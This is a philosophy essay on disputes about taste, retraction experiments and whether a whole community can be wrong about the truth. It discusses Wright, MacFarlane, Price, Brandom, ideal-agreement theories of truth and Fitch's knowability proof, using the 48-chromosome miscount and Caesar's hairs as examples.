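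Wright has since given up that proposal for another reason. He thinks Anna herself, not just a neutral onlooker, should be able to regard Ben's opinion as no worse than hers. That is hard if she thinks his opinion is false and falsehood is a fault. Wright now answers that falsehood is a fault only where a true claim has to represent something accurately. On his view, when Anna calls Ben's opinion about sushi false, she is only recording her disagreement.

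### What a speaker would be aiming at

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher who died in 1980, raised a difficulty for theories like MacFarlane's before they existed. Writing about tense, he considered the idea that a single utterance could be correct when people assess it now and incorrect when they assess it later. He objected that this doesn't help a speaker decide what to say, and asked whether the speaker should aim to be correct for as long as possible. Similarly, if Anna's remark about sushi is true as some people assess it and false as others do, she could ask whether she should try to satisfy as many of them as she can.

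Under MacFarlane's rule, she should say what is true by her own taste at the time. But as he acknowledged, only the speaker's own position matters under this rule, and contextualists could accept the same advice. He therefore added a second rule, that speakers must retract an earlier assertion if it isn't true as they assess it now. As a boy, MacFarlane told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. He no longer likes them, and would take the remark back if somebody reminded him of it. He wouldn't defend it by saying that they were tasty then, since their taste hasn't changed, or that he had only meant that they were tasty to him.

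So MacFarlane's theory depends heavily on whether people do retract such remarks, and experimenters can test that.

### Fish sticks and bubblegum

In *Predicates of personal taste*, Kneer (2021) based an experiment on MacFarlane's memory. Five-year-old John loves fish sticks and tells his sister Sally that they are delicious. Twenty years later, he no longer likes them. Some participants read that Sally then says, "So what you said back when you were five was false." Others read that she tells him he is required to take it back. On a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), average agreement was 2.24 with the first remark and 2.77 with the second. A similar story about building sandcastles produced similar results.

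People may be reluctant to hold a man to something he said as a child twenty years earlier, so Kneer tried a story in which a man stops liking salmon within a few weeks. The averages were 2.41 and 2.51. In a last experiment, with 297 participants, he compared people whose tastes had changed with people whose tastes had stayed the same. The table combines the stories about fish sticks, sandcastles and salmon.

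| The speaker called it delicious or fun, and | Agreement that this was false | Agreement that he is required to take it back |
|---|---|---|
| liked it then but not now | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| liked it then and still does | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| disliked it then and still does | 5.96 | 4.25 |

The first row is much closer to the second, as contextualists would expect, than to the third, which MacFarlane says it should resemble. The 4.25 is also surprising, because it shows that participants were neutral about whether the speaker had to take back his praise even when he had disliked the thing at the time. Kneer concludes that no rule of retraction governs assertion, which seems too general. The traveller expects the villager to withdraw his claim about the road because she and others may act on it, but nobody is relying on what a five-year-old said about fish sticks. "Required" is also a strong word.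 In an earlier study of claims about what might be the case, Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin asked instead whether it was "appropriate" for a speaker to take a claim back, and people tended to agree that it was. Wyatt and Ulatowski (2024), in *Taste predicates and retraction data*, re-examine Kneer's results and find problems in MacFarlane's own explanation of why retraction matters.

In the first experiment in Dinges and Zakkou's *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates* (2020), 289 participants imagined trying a new bubblegum called Yumble, telling a friend whether it was tasty, and changing their minds within a few weeks. In the scenario, the friend later reminds them of the remark. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to reply "What I said was false" and how likely they would be to reply "What I said was true", with each reply followed by what they now think of Yumble.

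| Change of taste | "What I said was false" | "What I said was true" |
|---|---|---|
| From liking Yumble to disliking it | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| From disliking Yumble to liking it | 54.3 | 38.1 |

These averages are middling because participants favored different answers. A typical participant rated one answer more than 50 points above the other. Confusion about the task alone doesn't explain this, because people clearly preferred to say that the original remark had been true when it was "I find Yumble tasty". Dinges and Zakkou suggest that "Yumble is tasty" has two readings, one that fits contextualism and one that fits relativism, and that different people pick different ones. That would explain the even split. It wouldn't by itself explain why so few of Kneer's participants sided with Sally, though people may be more willing to call their own old opinions false than to let someone else do so.

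### Why anyone argues about sushi

If neither Anna nor Ben is at fault, it is puzzling that they argue at all. Wright starts by noting that people say "Sushi is delicious", which is a bolder claim than "I like sushi". In his example, Filippo says that the sushi is delicious, learns that everyone else at the table regrets ordering it, and then says only that he is enjoying it. Wright thinks the bolder claim is useful because people often enjoy things more when they enjoy them together. They can also educate their tastes, and cooks and comedians can study what pleases people. Someone who calls sushi delicious is suggesting that others could come to enjoy it too. MacFarlane similarly suggests that people contradict each other about taste in order to change each other's tastes, since we want friends who laugh at our jokes and tell jokes that we find funny.

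Price likes this explanation but thinks that Wright and MacFarlane apply it too narrowly. In his view, the purpose of the words "true" and "false" is to coordinate attitudes on every subject. He first argued for this in 1983, by asking why nobody calls a question true, even though "That's true" would often be a useful way to second somebody else's question. His answer was that people gain from comparing their beliefs and settling the differences, because each can then draw on the experience of both, but that they have no general reason to want to share the same questions or desires.

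Price also thinks that Wright and MacFarlane can't explain why disputes about taste feel like disputes. If Anna knows that Ben's remark is inaccurate only by her standard, it is unclear why she should care. One diner could keep answering "Yes, please" to a waiter's offer of coffee and another "No, thank you" without the two having anything to settle. Price argues that Wright is mistaken to assume from the outset that neither side is at fault, because many quarrels about taste begin with each side thinking the other is wrong, and some never get past that stage.

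Price holds that speakers presume anyone who contradicts them is at fault, but that they can cancel this presumption. They can leave an argument through "escape hatches", such as saying "Well, I like it." He compares conversation to a game of paintball in which a player can stop play by calling "Time out!" A player who wore those words on his hat would never find out what the game was like. In the same comparison, Price says that MacFarlane puts the players in separate rooms and Wright takes away their weapons.

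Escape hatches also help with disputes that aren't about taste. In an example Price takes from Shapiro, Dr Adams says it is possible that a patient has Lyme disease, and Dr Brown says it isn't. They then discover that only Brown has seen the latest test, which rules the disease out. Brown still denies that Lyme disease is possible, but no longer thinks Adams made a mistake, given what Adams knew. Price says such disputes "evaporate". The doctors end up with one opinion, since Adams will now accept the test result, whereas Anna and Ben will probably keep their separate opinions and order different dishes.

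### Where the friction is greatest

This account partly answers Knowles's complaint that Price doesn't explain why people suspend the norm of truth for some subjects and not others. If the norm exists because agreement is useful, people should suspend it most readily where agreement brings them little. Anna and Ben have little need to agree about food, because she can eat sushi while he eats noodles. Two travellers who disagree about a bridge they are both about to cross have more reason to agree, so we should expect them to argue for longer and be slower to retreat to "That's just my opinion".

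A need to agree can't be the whole explanation, though. A couple who have to choose one dish for their wedding may argue fiercely without either thinking the other is mistaken about how it tastes. The bridge differs from the dish because one person's experience of it is good evidence for the other. If the carter saw the bridge fall, that matters as much to the traveller as to him, but Anna's pleasure in sushi is only weak evidence about whether Ben will like it. Price's 1983 argument already contained this idea, since he traced the value of arguing to the wider experience that people gain by pooling what they know. So his theory should predict the most friction where people expect to react alike.

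Foushee and Srinivasan, in *Faultless disagreement judgments track adults' estimates of population-level consensus over adjective-referent pairs*, report that when adults judge whether both sides of a disagreement could be right, their answers vary with how far they think people in general agree about the description. Kaiser and Rudin (2021) found that such judgments also depend on who is speaking and on the participants' own attitudes to the subject, and they take this to undermine the idea that faultless disagreement comes directly from the meanings of words like "tasty". If they are right, relativists are mistaken to build faultlessness into the meaning of "delicious". Price, by contrast, would expect speakers to take account of their circumstances.

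People still argue at length about films and novels with strangers they have no need to agree with. One possible reason, mentioned in *Disputing Taste*, is that such disputes help people align themselves with others who share their preferences. An argument about a film can be worth having even if it ends in disagreement, because each side has learned whose recommendations to ignore. This is also a kind of coordination, but people achieve it by sorting themselves into groups rather than by changing one another's minds.

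Price doubts that any subject is entirely without escape hatches. Kripke's problem about rules convinced him that two speakers arguing about anything might discover that they had been disposed to apply a word differently all along. The naturalist and the whaler, for example, begin by presuming that they mean the same thing by "fish" and that one of them is wrong. When they find that one classifies by fins and the other by gills, they can stop accusing each other of error. This seems a better description than saying that they never disagreed, since they had every reason to argue until they found out.

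People can stop arguing while one of them is still wrong. If two travellers agree to keep their own opinions about whether the bridge is standing, each still expects the other to be proved wrong at the river. The naturalist and the whaler can explain what they meant and find that both claims are true, but the travellers will still disagree about whether there is anything to walk across, whatever words they use.

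## Whether everyone can agree and still be wrong

From 1923 until 1956, biologists accepted that human cells contain 48 chromosomes. The zoologist Theophilus Painter had counted them under a microscope, textbooks repeated his figure, and later observers thought they saw 48 too. Then Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used a better method of separating the chromosomes and counted 46. Two travellers who disagree about a bridge can tell that one of them is wrong, but for about thirty years hardly anyone disagreed about the number of chromosomes, so few people had a reason to question it.

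Cases like this cause trouble for a theory that identifies truth with what a community's norms license, if it also holds that those norms are just what the members treat as correct. Richard Rorty came close to combining these ideas when he called truth "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) notes that he admitted the phrase was provocative. If everyone claims that p, then everyone treats the claim as correct, so the norms license it and it is true. The truth schema lets us drop the word "true", which leaves this formula:

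For every p, if everyone claims that p, then p.

In 1950, everyone with an opinion claimed that human cells had 48 chromosomes, so the formula implies that they did. Today everyone claims that human cells had 46 chromosomes in 1950, so the formula also implies that they had 46, which is a contradiction. Saying that what was true in 1950 is no longer true doesn't remove the contradiction, because the formula is about how many chromosomes there were and doesn't mention truth.

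For a few claims, everyone's agreement is enough to make them true. If everyone in a village treats raising a hat as a greeting, it is a greeting there. Reinikainen, in *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity*, calls a norm *attitude-immanent* if the whole community can't be mistaken about how to apply it, and *attitude-transcendent* if it can. A norm is *properly objective* if the things people are talking about help determine which applications are correct. Most people would expect the norms for counting chromosomes to be properly objective, with the cells determining the correct count.

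### Agreement in language and agreement in opinions

Wittgenstein considers this objection in section 241 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where an imagined critic asks whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true and what is false. He answers that what human beings *say* is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He adds that this is an agreement in their "form of life", not in their opinions.

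The biologists of 1950 agreed about what a chromosome is and how to count to 48. That agreement gave their sentence its truth condition, but whether the condition was met depended on the cells. So a theory that explains meaning by social practice doesn't have to accept the formula. Lewis's theory, for example, avoids it, since his convention selects a language, and which of its sentences are true depends on the world.

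In the next section of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein makes the distinction less sharp by saying that communication also requires agreement in judgments. His example is measurement. If people who counted the same ten apples usually got different totals and could never settle who was right, they would hardly have a practice of counting, and their word "ten" would mean very little. So people have to agree in many of their opinions to share a language, much as Davidson held. A community can still be wrong about something like chromosomes, though not in nearly all its counting.

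It can be hard to tell which of a community's agreed judgments belong to its language and which are only opinions. If everyone on the whaler's coast says that whales are fish, they may share a mistaken opinion about whales or may simply use "fish" for any finned animal in the sea. The chromosomes are an easier case because biologists accepted the new count and said that the old one had been wrong. A verdict that nobody ever takes back is harder. In 1980 Crispin Wright took Wittgenstein's remarks on rules to imply that when a whole community settles on a verdict, there is no further standard for it to meet. John McDowell objected that this gives up the ordinary idea that things are a certain way whether or not anyone investigates them. In section 241 Wittgenstein distinguishes agreement in language from agreement in opinions, but this doesn't settle the dispute because he doesn't explain there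 how past use of a word determines what is correct in a case where everyone goes wrong.

### Brandom's red swatch

Brandom, in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, tries to show that social norms can give claims a content that doesn't depend on what anyone accepts. He uses a pair of sentences much like "I will marry Jane" and "I foresee that I will marry Jane":

- "The swatch is red."
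- "I am entitled to claim that the swatch is red."

Here too, it seems that whenever a speaker may assert a sentence about a piece of cloth, she may also assert that she has the right to assert it, and vice versa. A theory that explains meaning by warranted assertibility alone would then give the two sentences the same meaning, so a remark about the cloth would be a remark about the speaker's rights.

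Brandom answers that the two sentences are incompatible with different things:

1. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.
2. Claims with the same content are incompatible with the same things.
3. "Rational beings never evolved" is incompatible with the speaker's being entitled to anything. It is compatible with the swatch's being red.
4. "There is no swatch here, but something is stimulating my optic nerve just as a red swatch would" is incompatible with the swatch's being red. It is compatible with the speaker's being entitled to say that it is, because she has excellent evidence.
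5. So the two sentences differ in content.

The same reasoning works for "I am committed to the claim that the swatch is red". A speaker can be entitled to say this just because she remembers asserting that the swatch is red, but she has to look at the swatch to be entitled to say that it *is* red.

The same reasoning applies to a whole community. "Human cells have 46 chromosomes" is incompatible with "Human cells have 48 chromosomes", but compatible with "Everyone claims that human cells have 48 chromosomes". So human cells don't have to have 48 chromosomes for everyone to claim that they do. If this is right, the formula doesn't follow from the meanings of the words.

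The difference is hard to notice in one's own case, since "I claim that the bridge is down, but it isn't" sounds absurd. Reichard (2010), in *Brandom's Pragmatist Inferentialism and the Problem of Objectivity*, explains how Brandom deals with this. The traveller can say he believes both that the bridge is down and that the carter thinks it isn't, without attributing a contradiction to her. In the carter's case, then, the state of the bridge is distinct from her opinion about it. She can then look at her own claims as he does.

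Brandom refuses to make the community as a whole the final judge. He thinks every scorekeeper distinguishes between what is correct and what people merely take to be correct, but scorekeepers may draw the line in different places. He says they share "the structure, not the content" of this distinction. Even a unanimous verdict is therefore only something people take to be correct.

### Where do the incompatibilities come from?

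Hale and Wright, in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content* (2010), object that Brandom's idea of incompatibility can't serve this purpose. First, it isn't clear how a commitment could rule out an entitlement. Suppose a dealer believes something without grounds, and it follows from this belief that his mare is sound. He is committed to the claim that she is sound, but a vet's report entitles him to believe that she is lame. He has both the commitment and the opposing entitlement, so Brandom must mean that there is a *rule* by which anyone committed to one of two incompatible claims forfeits entitlement to the other.

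But this rule seems to give the wrong results. Take the claim "Nobody knows anything about the colour of the swatch". It should be incompatible with "I am entitled to claim that the swatch is red" and compatible with "The swatch is red". Hale and Wright argue that it can't be both:

1. Anyone committed to "Nobody knows anything about the colour of the swatch" forfeits entitlement to "I am entitled to claim that the swatch is red".
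2. Speakers are entitled either to both of the sentences about the swatch or to neither. This was the original problem.
3. So anyone committed to "Nobody knows anything about the colour of the swatch" also forfeits entitlement to "The swatch is red".
4. So that claim is incompatible with the swatch's being red.

Line 4 is false, since a swatch can be red without anyone knowing. Brandom could reject line 2, but then people may sometimes assert one of the sentences about the swatch and not the other. Hale and Wright say that a theory of warranted assertibility could have distinguished those sentences without his help.

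Brandom had already tried to answer a version of this point, which he credited to Wright. He thinks scorekeepers assess entitlement in two stages. They first note what a speaker seems entitled to, then strike out whatever is incompatible with the speaker's other commitments. At the first stage, a speaker seems entitled to both sentences about the swatch or to neither, but scorekeepers may then strike out only one. He says older theories didn't make this distinction because they had only one notion of assertibility. The reply is consistent, but the second stage relies on facts about which claims are incompatible. If entitlement depends on incompatibility, Brandom can't explain incompatibility by entitlement without circularity.

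Hale and Wright's third example shows that the circle is hard to avoid. Compare these sentences:

- "All ravens are black."
- "We have evidence that all ravens are black, and no significant evidence against it."

"A grey raven is nesting in the Cairngorms" is incompatible with only the first sentence. Yet nobody could sensibly accept the second sentence while recognising that they were entitled to claim there was a grey raven, because whatever entitled them to claim that would be evidence against all ravens being black. So if we ask which claims and entitlements people can rationally accept together, the claim about the grey raven conflicts with both sentences. To get the right result, we have to consider only conflicts that come from the contents of the claims, but Brandom was trying to explain content.

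### Saying that everyone may be wrong

Brandom could take incompatibilities as given and still use them to argue that a whole community can be wrong. But it then matters whether he means the incompatibilities that speakers recognise or the ones that really hold.

If Brandom means the incompatibilities that speakers recognise, his argument shows that they may properly say "Perhaps we are all wrong", but it doesn't follow that they could all be wrong. Before anyone had proved otherwise, a Greek mathematician might have been entitled to suggest that some fraction multiplied by itself gives exactly 2, but no fraction could. If Brandom means the incompatibilities that hold whatever anyone thinks, then a whole community can be wrong, but he has assumed objectivity from the start.

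Reichard doubts that the argument even explains how speakers come to see that they may be wrong. A traveller could attribute beliefs to everyone she meets and still treat her own beliefs as the standard for theirs. If she said "The carter is mistaken," she would mean only that he disagreed with her, and she would never ask whether she was mistaken herself. One might reply that attributing beliefs requires understanding that beliefs can be false, but Reichard answers that Brandom's theory then presupposes the idea of objectivity it was meant to explain.

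People also change their minds, so perhaps they learn from past mistakes that their present beliefs may be false. Reichard imagines someone so persuasive that he convinces everyone of his views and never has to change them. He would have no occasion to notice the difference between his beliefs and the facts. A community that agreed completely would be in much the same position until something changed its mind, as a better way of preparing cells changed the biologists' minds.

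Reinikainen accepts that Brandom's argument establishes attitude-transcendence, meaning that everyone can be mistaken. But he points out that this leaves open what the right answer depends on. It might depend on the cells, on the whims of a deceiving demon, or on nothing at all. Brandom called the result "fairly weak" but thought it was enough.

One of Brandom's examples suggests how the world could constrain what people assert. Suppose a woman thinks that anything sour turns litmus paper red. She tastes a sour liquid, dips the paper in it and sees it turn blue. She now has incompatible commitments and has to give one up. Bernd Prien argued in 2010 that a community whose norms require people to resolve such conflicts answers to the world, since the liquid caused the conflict. Ronald Loeffler asked why we should think such people are trying to describe a liquid, when they might only be obeying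 a ban on making two sorts of assertion together.

Reinikainen thinks Brandom needs a claim about the world as well as one about norms. On Brandom's later view, a liquid *can't* turn the paper both red and blue in the same test, and a speaker *mustn't* claim that it does. Because the world and people's claims share this structure, claims can fit the world or fail to fit it. Reinikainen notes that *Making It Explicit* gives no independent argument for this picture of the world. If Brandom relies on it, he isn't getting objectivity from social norms alone.

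The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a related criticism. A review of his book *Truth and Justification* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his complaint that Brandom erases the distinction between the world that speakers share and the objective world. Brandom replied in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* that most facts don't depend on speakers. He said there have always been facts, even before anyone made claims, and one of the facts then was that nobody was making claims. He was trying to explain, in social terms, what people do when they give things authority over the correctness of what they say, and he said he wasn't using independent facts to explain objectivity. He acknowledged plenty of room for dispute about whether this was enough objectivity.

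Painter's miscount already shows that whole communities can be wrong, so Brandom doesn't have to prove it. His theory only has to allow it, and it does, as long as incompatibilities aren't simply whatever people accept. He also made the larger claim that norms of commitment and entitlement can explain objectivity by themselves, and the critics seem right that he hasn't shown this.

### Agreement in the long run

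In *The Social and the Real*, Kiryushchenko (2016) argues that Brandom's account needs to be supplemented with C. S. Peirce's idea of a community of inquirers that extends indefinitely into the future. The biologists of 1950 were only a small part of that community, and the rest of it would not accept their figure. Several philosophers have similarly proposed that truth is what people *would* agree on if they investigated well enough.

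| Philosopher | A claim is true if |
|---|---|
| Peirce | inquirers would permanently settle on it if they investigated for long enough |
| Hilary Putnam in the early 1980s | people would be warranted in asserting it under ideal conditions |
| Habermas in the 1970s | everyone would agree to it in a discussion that was open to all and free of coercion, where only the better argument counted |
| Wright | some attainable evidence warrants it, and would go on doing so however closely people examined that evidence and however much they added to it |

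All four proposals avoid the formula. In 1950, everyone accepted the claim that human cells have 48 chromosomes, but further investigation showed that it was false.

Putnam later gave up his version, partly because he couldn't see how anyone would know what the ideal conditions were. To judge from outside every theory that conditions were ideal, we would need the God's-eye view he had set out to avoid, and if we judged from within our own theory, we would only be approving of our own standards. Hale and Wright mention another difficulty, which Alvin Plantinga seems to have been the first to notice. The sentence "Nobody ever investigates under ideal conditions" is very likely true, but nobody in ideal conditions could be warranted in asserting it.

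According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Habermas also changed his mind, coming to think that empirical truth must connect successful justification with something in the objective world. He still thought that moral judgments have no such point of reference beyond justification.

Wright calls his own property *superassertibility*. A claim has it when the ordinary evidence for it stands up to any amount of further investigation, and ideal conditions aren't required. Hale and Wright recommend it to Brandom as a simpler way to distinguish truth from warrant. In unpublished notes that they quote, Brandom had raised a problem about what counts as improving one's information. If an improvement can add false beliefs, one of these could undermine any claim, however well supported, and nothing would be superassertible. If it can't, the theory seems to use the idea of truth to explain what truth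 is.

Hale and Wright answer that people could be required to have warrant for any new belief, and that false beliefs with good support become rarer as people learn more. They also try to define an improvement without using the word "true". On their definition, people's information improves when:

- they come to believe something, and it is so, or they stop believing something, and it isn't so;
- they don't come to believe anything that isn't so;
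- they don't stop believing anything that is so.

Replacing 48 with 46 counts as an improvement by this definition, but only because human cells have 46 chromosomes. Hale and Wright can accept this because they think they only need to show that truth and warrant are different standards, not to analyse truth in other terms. This makes their theory easier to defend, but the agreement of well-informed people then no longer explains why 46 is the right number.

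### The hairs on Caesar's head

If we ignore borderline cases of a hair, Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs on his head when the first dagger struck him in 44 BC. Nobody counted them, and mourners burned his body, so it seems nobody will ever find out which.

Peirce considered such cases, including lost books and forgotten details of history, in the 1878 essay where he describes truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He answered that we have no right to assume that any particular question would remain unanswered if people investigated for long enough. People have learned surprising things about the past from bones and ice, but whether the number of hairs was even doesn't seem to depend on whether we will ever find out.

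The example leads to a contradiction if truth is superassertibility and the evidence has gone for good:

1. No attainable evidence warrants "The number was even", so it isn't superassertible.
2. So "The number was even" isn't true.
3. By the truth schema, the number wasn't even.
4. By the same reasoning, the number wasn't odd.

A defender can avoid the contradiction by refusing to assert line 1, because nobody can show that evidence will never turn up. But then the defender can't say what most people would say, that the evidence is gone and the number was still either even or odd. The British philosopher Michael Dummett thought that difficulties like this gave us reason to stop assuming that every statement is either true or false.

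Another reply is that someone standing beside Caesar *could* have counted his hairs. If evidence available then is enough, the claim that he had an even number can be superassertible even though no one can check it today. But a careful counter would have reached an even number only because the number was even. The number of hairs would explain what people would have agreed on, not the other way round.

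People can also be wrong forever because evidence is missing. Suppose the only surviving evidence of how many hairs Caesar had is a very convincing letter from his barber, which gives the number as 40,000. The letter is a forgery, but everything that might have exposed it has been destroyed. Historians would all accept the figure, and no attainable evidence would overturn it. If Caesar had 40,001 hairs, the figure would be superassertible and false. Unlike the biologists' mistake, which later biologists could correct, this one refutes a theory of ideal agreement unless the theory lets inquirers use evidence that no longer exists.

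### Fitch's proof

All these theories seem to imply that people could find out any truth. An argument that the American logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963 shows that if people *can* know every truth, then somebody, at some time, *does* know each one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch learned of the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom researchers identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church. Fitch used it in a discussion of value, and philosophers did not begin to treat it as an objection to theories of truth until the 1970s.

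Let K*p* mean that someone at some time knows that *p*. The claim under examination is the *knowability principle*:

For every *p*, if *p*, then it is possible that K*p*.

The proof also uses four principles that look harmless:

- (A) Anyone who knows that *p* and *q* knows that *p* and knows that *q*.
- (B) If someone knows that *p*, then *p*.
- (C) Whatever we can prove without assumptions is necessarily so.
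- (D) If something is necessarily not so, it isn't possible.

The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that there is a truth nobody ever knows: *p* and not K*p*.
2. By the knowability principle, applied to the whole of line 1, it is possible that K(*p* and not K*p*).
3. Now suppose that someone does know this: K(*p* and not K*p*).
4. Then K*p* and K(not K*p*), by (A).
5. So K*p* and not K*p*, by (B).
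6. Line 5 is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 3 is false: not K(*p* and not K*p*).
7. Lines 3 to 6 didn't depend on line 1 or on the knowability principle, so by (C) it is necessary that not K(*p* and not K*p*).
8. So it isn't possible that K(*p* and not K*p*), by (D).
9. Line 8 contradicts line 2, so the supposition in line 1 is false. There is no truth that nobody ever knows.
10. So, for every *p*, if *p*, then K*p*.

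Suppose the number of Caesar's hairs was even and nobody ever knows that it was. Nobody could know both of these things, because if someone knew the number was even, it would be false that nobody ever knows.

Philosophers turned from actual to possible agreement to avoid saying that whatever everyone accepts is true. Fitch's proof now seems to commit them to saying that every truth is known by someone at some time. This conclusion concerns ignorance, whereas the formula about communal claims concerned error.

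### Ways to block the proof

Robert Nozick rejected principle (A), but Timothy Williamson and Mark Jago have given versions of the argument that don't need it. Replacing knowledge with rational belief doesn't help much either, since there are similar arguments about belief.

Williamson pointed out in 1982 that a defender of knowability could accept the proof as far as line 9 and reject line 10, which depends on inferring *p* from "not not *p*". Intuitionistic logic doesn't allow that inference. Intuitionists hold that we are justified in asserting something only if we have a way to establish it, and that showing its denial leads to a contradiction isn't always enough. In their logic, line 9 gives only "If *p*, then not not K*p*". They can therefore say both that no truths are unknown and that not all truths are known, which would be a contradiction in ordinary logic.

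Caesar's hairs still cause a problem. Line 9 implies, in intuitionistic logic too, that if nobody ever knows that *p*, then not *p*. So if nobody ever knows that the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it wasn't, then it was neither even nor not even, which is a contradiction. The intuitionist therefore has to deny that there are any questions to which nobody ever knows the answer. Philip Percival made this objection in 1990. The intuitionist can still say that not every question gets an answer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonathan Kvanvig's complaint that nobody has explained why we should prefer this to the plain statement that some questions never do.

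J. C. Beall defends a more radical change of logic, in which some contradictions are true. People might then both know and not know the same thing, and the contradiction in line 5 need not be impossible. Beall's evidence is the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence", which seems to lead to such a contradiction. Accepting true contradictions might be a good response to that strange sentence, but it is a lot to accept for the sake of a theory about the number of Caesar's hairs.

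Other philosophers restrict the knowability principle. Neil Tennant applies it only to claims that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes "The number was even and nobody ever knows that it was". This blocks line 2. Some critics have found the restriction arbitrary because it excludes exactly the kind of claim that causes trouble. Dummett proposed a less tailored restriction, on which only basic statements have to be knowable, and the truth of more complex statements derives from the truth of basic ones. But then "*p* and nobody ever knows that *p*" can be true even though nobody could find it out, so not every truth is something that people would agree on.

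Dorothy Edgington changed the principle in another way. Someone in a different possible situation might have counted Caesar's hairs and known that the number was even *in the situation where nobody counted*. The claim would no longer be self-defeating, because the counter would be in a different situation from the one the claim describes. But it is difficult to explain how the counter could think about precisely our situation, among the endless others in which nobody counts.

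Some of these replies may work against Fitch's proof, but none of them deals with the forged letter. Even if every truth could be known by someone in some situation, it wouldn't follow that the truth is whatever people would accept on the evidence they could get.

### Truth without agreement

We could stop identifying truth with agreement, whether actual or ideal. Rorty said he had swung between reducing truth to justification and holding that there is very little to say about truth. In his later work he leaned towards the second view and called truth indefinable. He thought people still need the word "true" to endorse claims, generalise about them and give warnings. In 1950, for example, a cautious biologist might have warned that the count of 48 human chromosomes was well supported but might not be true. Rorty called this no more than "the banal thought that we might be wrong", but it can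 give a biologist a reason to count again even when nobody disagrees.

Price's third norm doesn't mention agreement either. By that norm, the claim that human cells have 48 chromosomes was incorrect in 1950 because they didn't, even though there was nobody to censure it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Price and the Canadian philosopher Cheryl Misak describe what people do with the idea of truth rather than define it.

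The same entry distinguishes three projects often called theories of truth: explaining what makes a statement true, how we can tell whether it is true, and what speakers do when they call it true. The social account contributes most to the last. It can also help us tell whether a statement is true, since independent observers and open argument often expose mistakes. Once we drop the idea that truth is agreement, the account has no general explanation of what makes statements true.

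A deflationist would say that no general answer is needed. On this view, "Human cells have 46 chromosomes" is true because human cells have 46 chromosomes, and a theory of truth adds nothing to biologists' explanation of why they do.

Brandom is also a deflationist about truth, but he hopes to explain meaning by norms of correct inference. Shapiro (2004), in *Brandom on the Normativity of Meaning*, argues that if the deflationist's reasoning works for truth, a similar argument works for correct inference, and would undermine the main requirement that Brandom uses to argue for his theory of meaning. If Shapiro is right, Brandom can't both rely on deflationism to deal with communal error and keep that argument for explaining meaning by social norms.
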